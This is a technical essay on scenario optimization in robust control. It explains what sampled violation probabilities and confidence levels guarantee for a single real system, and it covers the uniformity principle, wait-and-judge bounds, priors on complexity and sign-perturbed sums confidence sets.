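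$$a = 0.45 + 0.5\left(1-e^{-8000(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right), \qquad b = 1 + s_2^2.$$

The nominal plant is at the centre of the square, where $s_1 = s_2 = 0$. Each of the 5,206 scenarios is a point drawn uniformly from the square and converted into four coefficients. The optimizer returned $k_1 = -0.50$ and $k_2 = -0.53$, and these gains are certified to keep the variance at or below 1.16 for all but at most 1 percent of the plants.

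Suppose somebody owns one such plant. Its coefficients are constant, so its long-run variance is a single number that either exceeds 1.16 or doesn't. Leaving aside the $\beta$ of $10^{-10}$, the owner can conclude that the points for which the variance exceeds 1.16 occupy at most 1 percent of the area of the square. The owner doesn't learn where these points are, how large the variance becomes there, or whether this plant is among them. To be 99 percent sure that the plant meets the bound, the owner would need a further premise, for example that every part of the square is equally credible. That premise is hard to justify, since the tutorial gives $s_1$ and $s_2$ no physical meaning and they are just a convenient way to write down the set.

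Equal areas of the square also correspond to very unequal ranges of the coefficients. The exponential in the formula for $a$ is so steep that $a$ rises from 0.45 to above 0.9 within a very short distance of the centre. By this formula, all the plants with $a$ below 0.9, including the nominal one, take up only about 0.2 percent of the square. A compensator could violate the bound on all of them and still meet a certificate that its violation probability is at most 1 percent. The formula may contain a misprint, because one of the plants that Campi and colleagues simulate has $a = 0.33$, which the formula cannot produce. But a similarly steep relation would have the same effect in any example.

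The compensator works well on the nominal plant ($a = 0.45$, $b = 1$, $c_1 = 0.2$, $c_2 = 0.5$), where the variance formula gives about 0.12. An owner who measures the coefficients accurately can do the same calculation and no longer needs the 1 percent figure. A measurement might also show that the plant is outside the set. If $b$ is 1.1, the formulas require $a$ to be very close to 0.95, so the certificate doesn't cover a plant with $b = 1.1$ and $a = 0.6$.

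In the tutorial's next example, the plant is known and the engineer samples disturbance sequences instead. The 1 percent can then be the share of future operating periods in which the design fails, provided the sampled sequences resemble the real ones.

### Stiffness, its logarithm and its inverse

The compensator's two auxiliary variables are unusual, but the same difficulty arises with a single familiar parameter. Suppose that the stiffness $\theta$ of a robot joint lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10 in some unit, and that the controller fails whenever $\theta$ is below 0.2. An engineer who knows only the range might draw $\theta$ uniformly. The failure set then has probability

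$$\frac{0.2-0.1}{10-0.1} = 0.0101.$$

But the range covers two orders of magnitude, and many engineers would consider a uniform distribution odd for such a quantity, since it puts about 90 percent of the draws above 1. The documentation of a simulation program, GoldSim's *Uniform Distribution*, notes that users often apply the log-uniform distribution to quantities with order-of-magnitude uncertainty. This means drawing $\log\theta$ uniformly, so that values from 0.1 to 1 are as likely as values from 1 to 10. The failure set now has probability

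$$\frac{\ln 0.2-\ln 0.1}{\ln 10-\ln 0.1} = 0.151.$$

Another engineer might describe the same joint by its compliance, $1/\theta$, which also lies between 0.1 and 10. The controller fails when the compliance is above 5, which has probability $5/9.9$ under a uniform distribution over compliance.

| Quantity drawn uniformly | Probability of the failure set | Expected failures in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
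| Stiffness | 1.0% | 1 |
| Logarithm of stiffness | 15.1% | 15 |
| Compliance | 50.5% | 51 |

The three engineers have the same range, controller and failure set. If an engineer draws uniformly in a variable $g(\theta)$, the density of $\theta$ is proportional to $|g'(\theta)|$. This density is constant for stiffness, proportional to $1/\theta$ for its logarithm and to $1/\theta^2$ for compliance. Using the logarithm therefore puts more draws at the low end, where the failures are, and using compliance puts even more there. A certificate that the violation probability is at most 2 percent would be true for the first engineer and false for the other two.

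For a population of joints, the engineers could measure a sample to find out which of the three distributions is right, because the actual spread of stiffness is the same whatever variable describes it. Measuring a single joint would show whether its stiffness is above 0.2, but not which distribution had been right, because a single joint has no spread.

### The uniformity principle

Uniform sampling has a more serious defence than convenience. It starts from the idea that an engineer who doesn't know the distribution may still know something about its shape. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, introduce the problem with a mass on a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The average response to a slow force is about 2.31 if stiffness is uniform over this range, and 2.00 if a precise manufacturing process keeps it close to the middle. An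 engineer who doesn't know which applies could look for a conclusion that holds for every distribution in some plausible class.

The class $\mathcal{F}$ of distributions is modeled on manufacturing errors. For example, a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads may come out anywhere between 30 and 70. Under the assumptions behind the class, errors upward and downward are equally likely, and large errors are no more likely than small ones. Let $q_i$ be the deviation of the $i$-th parameter from its nominal value, with $|q_i| \le r_i$. The class contains every distribution in which the deviations are independent and each has a density that is symmetric about zero and does not increase with distance from zero. It also allows a parameter to equal its nominal value with probability one.

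Let $G$ be the set of deviations for which the system meets its requirement. Suppose that $G$ is convex, so that the straight line between any two good points consists of good points, and symmetric, so that if $q$ is good then $-q$ is too. The *uniformity principle* is that

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Pr_f(q \in G) = \Pr_{\text{uniform}}(q \in G).$$

The uniform distribution over the full range gives the lowest probability of success of any distribution in $\mathcal{F}$. If a system passes 99 percent of uniform draws, it would pass at least 99 percent of draws from any other distribution in the class. Barmish and Lagoa first proved a result of this kind for stability problems, in *The uniform distribution* (1997).

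A density that is symmetric about the nominal value and never rises away from it is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals centred at that value. Widening one of these intervals can't increase the share of it that lies in a convex set symmetric about the same value. The widest intervals are therefore the least favourable, and using them for every parameter gives the uniform distribution over the whole range.

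Barmish and Lagoa wanted to justify operating a system somewhat outside the bounds within which classical theory guarantees stability. In an example with twelve uncertain coefficients, that guarantee ends when the coefficients may deviate by 0.021. When Barmish and Lagoa allowed deviations of 0.03, about 99.95 percent of uniform draws were stable. The set of stable systems need not be convex and symmetric, so they applied the principle to a smaller set that is. This gave an estimated probability of stability of at least 99.69 percent for every distribution in the class.

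The principle can fail when the conditions on $G$ do not hold. Lagoa and Barmish describe a circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output must not exceed 96.3 volts. The circuit meets this limit with probability 0.69 under a uniform distribution over the full range, but with probability only 0.49 under a uniform distribution over a smaller rectangle around the nominal values, which also belongs to the class. Many of the failures lie close to the nominal values, so they are more likely under a distribution concentrated there. In such cases the engineer has to search for the worst rectangle, which becomes impractical with many parameters. Bai and colleagues object that convexity and symmetry generally do not hold for the sets that matter in robustness problems. Lagoa and Barmish can relax these conditions to some extent. For example, the principle also holds if $G$ contains, together with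 each of its points, the whole box between that point and the nominal values.

### Whether the principle supports a credence about $\theta^*$

With a single parameter, any interval of good values that includes the nominal one satisfies this relaxed condition. The principle therefore applies to the arm whose friction lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and whose controller fails above 0.4996. If the nominal value is 0.3, and the engineer's credence about $\theta^*$ is symmetric about 0.3 and never increases with distance from it, then the credence in failure is at most 0.1 percent. The engineer doesn't have to specify anything else about the distribution, which is an advantage over having to defend a particular one.

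But the engineer still needs evidence for the shape. A manufacturer who aims at 0.3 and misses by small amounts in both directions has some evidence. In an old arm of unknown history, wear may have raised the friction, which makes high values more credible than low ones. With several parameters, the engineer must also assume independence, which fails if, say, temperature affects both friction and stiffness. Not knowing where in the range $\theta^*$ lies doesn't justify using the principle, because it doesn't show that deviations are symmetric or that large ones are no more likely than small ones.

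The principle doesn't cover the worst possible arm either. Suppose the true friction is 0.4998. The distribution that describes this arm exactly puts all its probability at 0.4998, so it isn't symmetric about 0.3 and isn't in the class. The only distribution in the class concentrated on a single value is the one at the nominal value. "Worst case" here therefore means the least favourable distribution in the class, and a controller can do well under every distribution in the class but fail on every run of the actual arm.

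The result also still depends on the choice of variable when the principle is applied. For the joint with stiffness between 0.1 and 10, an engineer working with stiffness would take the midpoint, 5.05, as nominal and obtain a limit of 1.0 percent on the credence in failure. An engineer working with the logarithm of stiffness would take 1 as nominal and obtain a limit of 15.1 percent. Both apply the principle correctly, but they disagree about whether errors are symmetric in absolute or proportional terms, and they need knowledge about the joint to resolve this.

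Campi and Calafiore give another way to get from the sampling distribution to a credence, without assuming symmetry. They consider participants who share a decision but have different opinions about the uncertain quantity. If one participant draws the scenarios, and another assigns every set of values at most $\alpha$ times the probability that the first assigns it, then a violation probability of at most $\epsilon$ for the first is at most $\alpha\epsilon$ for the second. The same reasoning applies when a computer draws the scenarios and the system's owner has the opinion. If the computer samples uniformly and the owner's credence density is never more than five times the uniform density, a violation probability of at most 1 percent under uniform sampling is at most 5 percent under the owner's credence.

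The multiplier grows as the owner learns more. Suppose that a measurement determines the arm's friction to within 0.01 either way, and that the owner regards all values in this interval as equally credible. The interval is one-twentieth of the original range, so $\alpha$ is 20 and the limit rises from 1 percent to 20 percent. The limit rises because most of the earlier test's draws were values that the owner has now ruled out, not because the arm has become more dangerous. A new test on the narrow interval would be more informative.

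An engineer can therefore derive a credence about $\theta^*$ from uniform sampling only by adding another credence about its shape or its density. The principle of Barmish and Lagoa helps someone who already holds a suitable credence avoid false precision, but an engineer who starts with only a range can't derive a credence from it.

### What the conventional reading is good for

Engineers can sample a parameter without claiming that it is random, for example to compare designs. In *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems*, Ray and Stengel used the probability of instability to compare three controllers for an aircraft with forward-swept wings. Running every controller on the same draws keeps such a comparison fair. The table of low-gain and high-gain controllers did not do this, because it gave each controller its own spread.

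Even a fair comparison may depend on $P$ if each controller fails where the other works. Sometimes, though, one failure set contains the other. The low-gain controller is stable for every $\mu$ between 0.9243 and 1.0625, while the high-gain controller can be stable only between 0.9902 and 1.0001. The low-gain controller therefore can't have the higher probability of instability under any distribution applied to both. This conclusion also holds for a single plant with an unknown $\mu$, because the low-gain controller stabilizes every plant that the high-gain one does.

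An engineer may prefer a controller with a larger failure set. In *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, Crespo, Slagel and Kenny (2024) tuned controllers for a set of 100 possible plants with two uncertain parameters. One controller met its requirements on all 100, but would have failed after an arbitrarily small change to one of the plants. Another met them on all 100 and under all the small changes to the plants that the authors allowed for. They consider this second controller more robust, even though its failure set had a larger total area and came closer to some of the changed plants than the first controller's did. They prefer measured scenarios, because these avoid the "subjectivity" of choosing a distribution. Without experimental data, they suggest simulating scenarios from an assumed distribution, which the engineer must still choose.

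Sampling is also good for finding faults. If the controller fails on a draw of 0.4997, it fails in simulation on an arm with that friction, whatever distribution produced the draw. The engineer can find out why and repair the controller, or check whether the real arm could have such a value. The best distribution for finding faults is one that finds failures quickly. In the friction example, 1,375 uniform draws over the full range have about a 75 percent chance of hitting the failure set. An engineer who suspects trouble at high friction and draws only between 0.49 and 0.5 has a 98 percent chance with just 100 draws. The share of failures in that search, about 4 percent, has no significance of its own.

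The third use, which first attracted control theorists, is to approximate a worst-case problem that nobody can solve exactly. In *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019) set up the problem in a way that suits one real system, because their parameter takes "a fixed, albeit unknown, value". They seek the decision with the lowest cost under the worst value of that parameter. Sampling replaces the worst value in the whole set with the worst among the draws, so it can underestimate the worst-case cost but never overestimate it. The distribution is used here to search the set, and their main requirement is that it gives some probability to every open region, so that sampling eventually reaches all of them. Bai and colleagues show that the uniform distribution needs the fewest draws in their setting to find the maximum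 of functions that cannot change too abruptly. Even so, the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Assif P. K. and colleagues give an example with 20 uncertain parameters, each between $-1$ and $1$. The cost of a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 is $xM - M^2$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value among the parameters. The best decision is $x = 0$, and its worst-case cost is 0, which occurs when all 20 parameters are zero. The cost ranges from $-1$ to $0.25$, and after a million uniform draws the sampled worst case was still wrong by about 0.25.

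The error is this large because draws near the centre are rare. All 20 parameters are smaller than 0.5 in absolute value with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. A million draws will therefore typically contain nothing much closer to the centre than $M = 0.5$, where the cost of $x = 0$ is $-0.25$. Sampling still leads to the right decision in this example, and the probability that a new draw has a higher cost than the sampled worst case is only about one in a million. But the sampled worst case is a poor estimate of the true one, because the region with higher costs has very little probability under the uniform distribution. To bound the error, an engineer needs more information, such as how quickly the cost can change with the parameters.

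## What the confidence level means before and after sampling

Once an engineer has drawn the scenarios and computed a design, the design's violation probability is fixed but unknown, like the system's true parameter $\theta^*$. That probability is either at most $\epsilon$ or above it.

Shang and You (2019) observe in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* that the solution of a scenario program is a random variable because it depends on the sample, and that its violation probability is therefore random too. The confidence parameter $\beta$ refers to this stage, before the sample is drawn. After the draw, the solution and its violation probability are both fixed, so $\beta$ no longer describes them.

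Suppose the controller for the arm with friction between 0.1 and 0.5 fails when friction is above 0.495. Under uniform sampling, its violation probability $V$ is 0.0125, which is too high for a certificate at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The controller passes all 1,375 scenarios with a probability of about 3 in 100 million. If that happens, the engineer holds a false certificate. It would be wrong to say that this certificate has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, since $V$ was already 0.0125 before sampling.

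On the frequentist reading, $1-\beta$ describes how the procedure performs over repeated samples. The share of issued certificates that are false can be much larger than $\beta$. Suppose a company sets $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so each controller must pass 299 scenarios. Of the controllers its engineers submit, 90 percent have $V = 0.011$ and 10 percent have $V = 0.001$. A controller with $V = 0.011$ passes with probability 3.7 percent, within the 5 percent limit, and one with $V = 0.001$ passes with probability 74 percent. But bad controllers are so common among the submissions that they make up 31 percent of those that pass. If every submission had $V = 0.011$, all the company's certificates would be false. The share depends on the mix of submissions, which $\beta$ does not describe.

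### Bounds that depend on the observed complexity

The difference between the two readings matters most when the engineer wants to use something learned from the sample. The binomial bound depends on the number of decision variables $d$, but often far fewer than $d$ scenarios are support constraints, and the engineer may then hope for a better certificate.

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, provide one, in which the violation level is a function $\epsilon(k)$ of the number of support constraints. They give a formula for a suitable function. For each $k$, let $t(k)$ be the solution between 0 and 1 of

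$$\frac{\beta}{N+1}\sum_{m=k}^{N}\binom{m}{k}t^{m-k} = \binom{N}{k}t^{N-k},$$

and set $\epsilon(k) = 1 - t(k)$. If $s^*_N$ is the number of support constraints, then under mild conditions

$$P^N\{V(x^*_N) > \epsilon(s^*_N)\} \le \beta.$$

In one example, Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points in a space of 100 dimensions and computed the smallest sphere that contained them all. The centre and radius make 101 decision variables, but only 28 points were support constraints. With $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the new bound on the probability that a further point falls outside the sphere was 6.71 percent, while the binomial bound was 15.17 percent. Because they had generated the points themselves, they could also calculate that the true probability was 3.67 percent. In 500 repetitions, the number of support constraints ranged from 20 to 43, and the true probability never exceeded the new bound.

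Both sides of the inequality $V(x^*_N) > \epsilon(s^*_N)$ vary from sample to sample. The theorem limits how often the left side exceeds the right over all samples together, but not how often this happens among the samples with exactly 28 support constraints. Campi and Garatti caution that their results "do not have a conditional validity".

Later work has improved the bounds without changing this. According to *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025), a more recent wait-and-judge bound needs no additional assumptions about the problem or the algorithm. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) states a version with both lower and upper limits on $V$, and its confidence also refers to the whole sample. A function in the *Scen-Opt* (2026) toolbox takes the observed complexity, $N$ and $\beta$ and returns the two limits. A user who enters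 28 and gets back a percentage can easily forget the distinction and read the result as a statement about designs with 28 support constraints.

### The V-shaped and U-shaped constraints

Garatti and Campi use a small example to show how badly that can go wrong. The design is a point in the plane, and each scenario is a curve that the point must not lie below. The optimizer places the point as low as possible. With probability $q$ the curve is U-shaped, and its lowest point is at a random height on a vertical segment. Otherwise it is V-shaped, and its tip is at a random place on a horizontal segment. All the V-shaped curves lie above all the U-shaped ones.

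Normally the sample contains at least two V-shapes. The lowest permitted point is then where two of them cross, so there are two support constraints. This point also lies above every U-shape, so only V-shapes can be violated and $V$ is at most $1-q$.

A single support constraint appears only if all the scenarios are U-shapes, or all but one. With U-shapes alone, the highest of them determines the design, and the point lies below every V-shape. With one V-shape in the sample, the design sits at its tip, which is too low for every V-shape whose tip is elsewhere. In both cases

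$$V(x^*_N) \ge 1-q.$$

The probability of such a sample is

$$q^N + Nq^{N-1}(1-q),$$

which for $q = 0.5$ and $N = 20$ is $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

Given one support constraint, $V$ is at least 0.5, so the probability that $V$ is at most 0.4 is zero. An engineer who saw one support constraint and put $d = 1$ into the binomial bound would instead get a probability of 99.996 percent with 20 scenarios.

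The wait-and-judge bound is valid, but it gives no protection in this situation either. For $N = 20$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the formula gives $\epsilon(1) \approx 0.45$ and $\epsilon(2) \approx 0.52$. The table shows the results for $q = 0.5$.

| Support constraints observed | Two | One |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 99.998% | 0.002% |
| Wait-and-judge bound on $V$ | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| True $V$ | at most 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
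| Bound correct | always | never |

The bound fails for 2 in 100,000 samples, far less often than the permitted 1 in 1,000. But it fails for every sample with one support constraint, and only for those samples.

Making $q$ smaller brings $V$ arbitrarily close to 1 in the samples with one support constraint. So for any level $\epsilon$ below 1, there is a version of the example in which every design with one support constraint has $V > \epsilon$. Therefore no useful bound on the probability of a bad design, *given* the observed complexity, can hold for every sampling distribution. Garatti and Campi stress that this limitation is inherent in the problem, so a cleverer proof would not remove it. In their view, an unconditional bound can be used to evaluate a method and can help someone choose between algorithms, but judging the particular solution a method has produced requires a conditional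 claim, which needs further assumptions.

### What the complexity leaves out

Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, identifies the missing information exactly. Let $p_n(k)$ be the probability that a sample of $n$ scenarios leads to complexity $k$. For a broad class of methods, which includes the usual convex programs, the average violation probability given complexity $k$ is

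$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid k] = 1 - \frac{p_{N+1}(k)}{p_N(k)}\cdot\frac{N+1-k}{N+1}.$$

Similar formulas that use larger samples determine the whole distribution of $V$. They are based on adding a new scenario to the sample. If the design already satisfies that scenario, the design and its complexity stay the same, so how $p_n(k)$ changes with $n$ gives information about $V$.

If $p_n(k)$ is the same for all $n$, the average is $k/(N+1)$, as it is when the number of support constraints is always $k$. For one support constraint and 20 scenarios, this would be 4.8 percent. But in the example with $q = 0.5$, $p_{21}(1)$ is only about half of $p_{20}(1)$, because with one more draw the chance of not getting a second V-shape is much lower. The formula gives an average of 50.1 percent in that case.

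An engineer who observes $k$ at one sample size doesn't learn how probable $k$ would be at others. Calafiore suggests deriving these probabilities mathematically, bounding them from the structure of the problem, or estimating them by simulation. Simulation is possible when a computer generates the scenarios, because the engineer can then run the whole design procedure many times. But it works poorly for rare complexities. In the example, the probability of interest is only 20 in a million. By Calafiore's general error bound, estimating ten probabilities to within one in a million, with 99.9 percent confidence, would take about 5 trillion runs.

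Testing the finished design on new scenarios is usually easier. Shang and You describe the standard calculation, in which 10 failures in 100 tests give an upper bound of 30.45 percent on $V$ at $\beta = 10^{-6}$. This bound holds for each given design, whatever complexity the engineer saw when computing it. In the example, a design with one support constraint would fail about half of its new tests, which would reveal the problem. The confidence still refers to repetitions of the test and not to the particular test results, but it no longer depends on the design sample. Shang and You also derive a sharper bound that combines the number of support constraints with the test failures. Its confidence covers the design sample and the test sample together, so it isn't guaranteed for each given design.

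### Adding a prior on the complexity

Garatti and Campi restore conditional claims by adding a prior, which describes the engineer's degrees of belief before seeing the data. A complete prior would cover every possible sampling distribution, which they consider very hard to write down. They show that a prior on $p_h$, the probability that the problem leads to $h$ support constraints, is enough.

Let $b_h(\epsilon)$ be the largest probability, under any sampling distribution the engineer considers possible, of getting both $h$ support constraints and a design with $V > \epsilon$. This joint outcome can't be more probable than $b_h(\epsilon)$, and it can't be more probable than $p_h$ either. Averaging over the prior gives

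$$\Pr(V > \epsilon \mid h) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\min\{p_h,\, b_h(\epsilon)\}]}{\mathbb{E}[p_h]}.$$

The cruder bound from before 2008, with $h$ in place of $d$, is an upper limit for $b_h(\epsilon)$, and Garatti and Campi derive a tighter one. Under either bound, $b_h(\epsilon)$ falls steeply towards zero once $\epsilon$ is somewhat larger than $h/N$. The right-hand side is then small too, unless the engineer was already nearly sure that $h$ support constraints would be very rare.

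An experiment tested this on a collection of 68,040 images, each described by 25 numbers. Finding the most compact box that contained the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen images was a problem with 50 decision variables, and the solution had 13 support constraints. With a flat prior over the possible distributions of the complexity, the bound supports a strong belief that fewer than 7 percent of new images fall outside the box. The experiment was repeated 10,000 times, and in the runs with 13 support constraints, the measured violation probabilities agreed with the bound.

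Garatti and Campi argue that the conclusions depend little on the prior. In one of their examples, an engineer with 20 scenarios believes that $q$ in the problem of V-shapes and U-shapes is either 0.1 or 1, and gives $q = 1$ a credence of only $10^{-7}$. If $q$ is 1, there are only U-shapes, so a single support constraint is normal and harmless. But if $q$ is 0.1, a single support constraint has probability $1.81 \times 10^{-18}$. After seeing one, the engineer is practically certain that $q$ is 1, and ends up with almost the same bound as someone who believed it from the start. Only an engineer who had completely ruled out $q = 1$ would get no assurance that $V$ is below 0.9.

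This result depends heavily on the observation being extremely improbable when $q$ is 0.1. If the alternative to $q = 1$ is $q = 0.5$, a single support constraint has a probability of $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ under that alternative, which is 200 times the engineer's initial credence of $10^{-7}$ in $q = 1$. The engineer would then remain 99.5 percent sure that $q$ is 0.5 and that the design fails on at least half of all new scenarios. A colleague who started with a credence of 50 percent in each value would be almost certain that $q$ is 1 and that the design fails on less than half of them.

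Another of their examples shows that a flat prior is not always a neutral choice. With 2,500 scenarios, 10 support constraints and $d = 10$ decision variables, a flat prior gives a credence of at least 99.77 percent that $V$ is at most 0.01. With $d = 1{,}000$ and all else equal, the guaranteed credence is only 6.17 percent. A flat prior spreads credence over 11 possible complexities in the first problem and 1,001 in the second, so 10 support constraints are a much less expected result in the second. Adding 990 dummy variables that have no effect on the design would turn the first problem into the second. An engineer who knew they were dummies would not hold a flat prior, so this is another case where ignorance alone does not determine a distribution.

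The practical effect is smaller than these percentages suggest. For $d = 1{,}000$, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.015 brings the credence back to at least 99.86 percent. A moderate change in the prior therefore tends to shift the violation level only a little. Garatti and Campi leave open where the prior comes from, but they mention experience with similar problems, where an engineer can record how often each complexity occurred.

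### Why a very small beta helps

Engineers who don't want to adopt a prior have a simpler remedy, which is to make $\beta$ tiny. Let $E$ be anything the engineer might notice about the sample, such as the number of support constraints. A bad design together with $E$ can't be more probable than a bad design alone, so

$$P^N\{V > \epsilon \mid E\} = \frac{P^N\{V > \epsilon \text{ and } E\}}{P^N(E)} \le \frac{\beta}{P^N(E)}.$$

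If $\beta = 10^{-10}$ and an event occurs in one sample out of 10,000, the probability of a bad design given that event is at most one in a million. The argument also works for wait-and-judge bounds, with $\epsilon(s^*_N)$ in place of $\epsilon$. Campi and Garatti use it to explain why their bound is still informative. High violation after a small number of support constraints is possible only if that small number was very unlikely to appear.

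In the example with $q = 0.5$, the probability of observing one support constraint is $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the ratio of $\beta$ to this probability is about 50, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability. With $\beta = 10^{-10}$, the ratio is 5 in a million, but the bound on $V$ is weaker. With only 20 scenarios, $\epsilon(1)$ rises from 0.45 to 0.78. The bound weakens less with larger samples, because the number of scenarios required grows slowly as $\beta$ shrinks.

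If the company with many bad submissions also tightens $\beta$ from 0.05 to $10^{-6}$, the share of bad controllers among those that pass falls from 31 percent to about 9 in a million. With the same change, a company whose submissions all have $V = 0.011$ would still issue only false certificates, but just one for every 4 million submissions.

The engineer can use the inequality without knowing $P^N(E)$. Call a complexity misleading if more than one in 10,000 samples with that complexity lead to a bad design. With $\beta = 10^{-10}$, the theorem limits the probability of a bad design to $10^{-10}$. If the probability of observing a misleading complexity were one in a million or more, the probability of a bad design would exceed that limit. So under every sampling distribution, the engineer has less than one chance in a million of observing a misleading complexity.

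That figure is again a probability from before the draw, so an engineer who applies it to the sample at hand assumes that nothing so rare has happened. Most people would accept this assumption unless they had specific evidence against it, such as seeing only one support constraint when they know that half of all scenarios are V-shapes. The event $E$ must also be reasonably broad, because under a continuous distribution the exact list of sampled values has probability zero, and conditioning on it makes the limit meaningless.

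### Why it does not help with epsilon

With $\beta = 10^{-10}$, an engineer can treat $V \le \epsilon$ as established for most purposes, but this doesn't guarantee that the controller will work on one real system. Even if a proof showed that the controller fails exactly when friction is above 0.4996, leaving no sampling error, an arm with $\theta^* = 0.4998$ would still fail on every run.

The same is true for an owner who has some credence about $\theta^*$. If the owner's credence density is at most five times the uniform density, their credence in failure is at most 5 percent if the certificate is true, plus their credence that the certificate is false. Reducing the latter from one in a million to zero lowers the bound only from 5.0001 percent to 5 percent. Halving the bound with the same credence density requires halving $\epsilon$.

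## Frequentist guarantees for one real system

An owner who doesn't want to state a credence about $\theta^*$ can take measurements from the system itself. The parameter is fixed, and all the randomness comes from measurement noise, disturbances during the runs and any random draws by the computer. A frequentist guarantee bounds how often the procedure, repeated on this same system, would produce a controller that fails. Since nobody knows $\theta^*$, the bound has to hold for every value it might have.

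### Covering the true parameter

A confidence set $C$ is a set of parameter values that an engineer computes from data with a procedure that satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta^*}\{\theta^* \in C\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } \theta^*.$$

The set varies from experiment to experiment, but $\theta^*$ is fixed. Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of experiments in which the set may fail to contain $\theta^*$.

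Suppose the engineer then proves that a controller meets its requirement for every member of $C$. The controller can fail on the real system only if $C$ has missed $\theta^*$, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta^*}\{\text{verified controller fails on } \theta^*\} \le \Pr\nolimits_{\theta^*}\{\theta^* \notin C\} \le \alpha.$$

The engineer can use the same data to design the controller, because the argument only requires the controller to work on all of $C$. If disturbances also affect the outcome, the proof has to account for them, for instance by allowing any gust below a certain strength.

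Like $\beta$, $\alpha$ describes the procedure, not the set that one experiment produced. It is also a probability over all experiments, including those in which the engineer finds no controller that works on all of $C$ and installs none. If verification succeeds in only 10 percent of experiments and $\alpha$ is 5 percent, up to half of the installed controllers could be bad.

Some methods offer a weaker kind of coverage that looks similar. In *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (2024), the coverage probability is over a joint random draw of the system and the information used to predict its dynamics. Coverage can therefore be 95 percent even if the sets always miss for one system in 20, as long as they always succeed for the rest. This is useful to a manufacturer with many systems, but it doesn't protect the owner of a system for which the sets always miss.

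### Sign-perturbed sums

Textbook confidence sets usually rely on approximations that become accurate only as the amount of data grows. Csáji, Campi and Weyer (2018), in *Sign-Perturbed Sums*, give a construction whose coverage is exact for any number of measurements. They assume that

$$Y_t = \varphi_t^{\top}\theta^* + N_t, \qquad t = 1,\ldots,n,$$

where $Y_t$ is a measured output, $\varphi_t$ is a list of known inputs and $N_t$ is noise. For a robot joint, $\varphi_t$ could be the speed at which the engineer turns it, $Y_t$ the torque this takes, and $\theta^*$ the friction coefficient. The noise terms must be independent of one another, and each must be symmetric about zero. Their distributions can be unknown and can differ from one measurement to the next.

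For any candidate $\theta$, the engineer computes the prediction errors $Y_t - \varphi_t^{\top}\theta$ and combines them into a reference sum. The engineer then flips the signs of the errors at random and computes the sum again, and does this $m-1$ times:

$$H_0(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\varphi_t\,(Y_t-\varphi_t^{\top}\theta), \qquad H_i(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} s_{i,t}\,\varphi_t\,(Y_t-\varphi_t^{\top}\theta),$$

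where each $s_{i,t}$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The candidate stays in the confidence set unless the size of $H_0$ is among the $q$ largest of the $m$ sums. (The full method also rescales the sums, which affects the shape of the set but not its coverage, and breaks ties at random.)

At the true parameter, the prediction errors are pure noise. Flipping the sign of symmetric noise doesn't change its distribution, so the reference sum is equally likely to take any of the $m$ places in the ranking. It is among the $q$ largest with probability $q/m$, and therefore

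$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta^*}\{\theta^* \in C\} = 1-\frac{q}{m}.$$

At a wrong candidate, the errors also contain a systematic part, which adds up in the reference sum and largely cancels in the others. Suppose an engineer turns a joint four times at speed 1 and measures torques of 0.33, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.27. For the candidate 0.3, the errors are 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.03. Their sum has size 0.01, and most ways of flipping the signs give a larger sum. For the candidate 0.2, all four errors are positive and add up to 0.39. Only flipping all four signs or none gives a sum that large, so with enough measurements the method would reject this candidate.

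In one of their simulations, Csáji and colleagues estimated two coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3, from 25 measurements. They used 99 sign-flipped sums and $q = 5$, which gives the confidence set a coverage of exactly 95 percent. Not knowing the noise distribution makes the set only a little larger. When the noise was Gaussian, the set's average area exceeded that of the standard exact set for Gaussian noise by 20 percent with 25 measurements and by 6 percent with 200.

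The set can have an awkward shape, which makes it hard to verify a controller on all of it. Csáji and colleagues therefore compute an ellipsoid that contains the set, and so covers $\theta^*$ at least as often. For eight parameters and 3,200 measurements, the computation took about 23 seconds on a laptop. *Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems* (2024) extends exact coverage to models in which past outputs influence the present one, as they do in most machines.

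A set with exact coverage can still be large. *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Method* (2024) notes that the set can even be unbounded, which happens when the inputs, with or without the sign flips, do not vary in enough directions. Almost no controller will work for every system in an unbounded set. For a single parameter, *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Identification Method* (2024) bounds the interval's length with high probability for any number of measurements.

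### When the set misses

The guarantee depends on the assumptions about the noise and the model. When Csáji and colleagues made each noise term depend partly on the previous one, the coverage of a nominal 95 percent set fell to 88.8 percent. Keeping each random sign the same for ten measurements in a row raised coverage to 94.4 percent. The textbook approximation had 88.3 percent coverage on the same problem.

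A model of the wrong form is a more serious problem. In another of their simulations, the true system had three coefficients but the model had only two. The set contained the best two-coefficient approximation in 95.09 percent of a million runs. They describe this as robustness, which is accurate for estimation. But no two-coefficient model can reproduce the true system, so a controller that works for every pair in the set may still fail on the real system.

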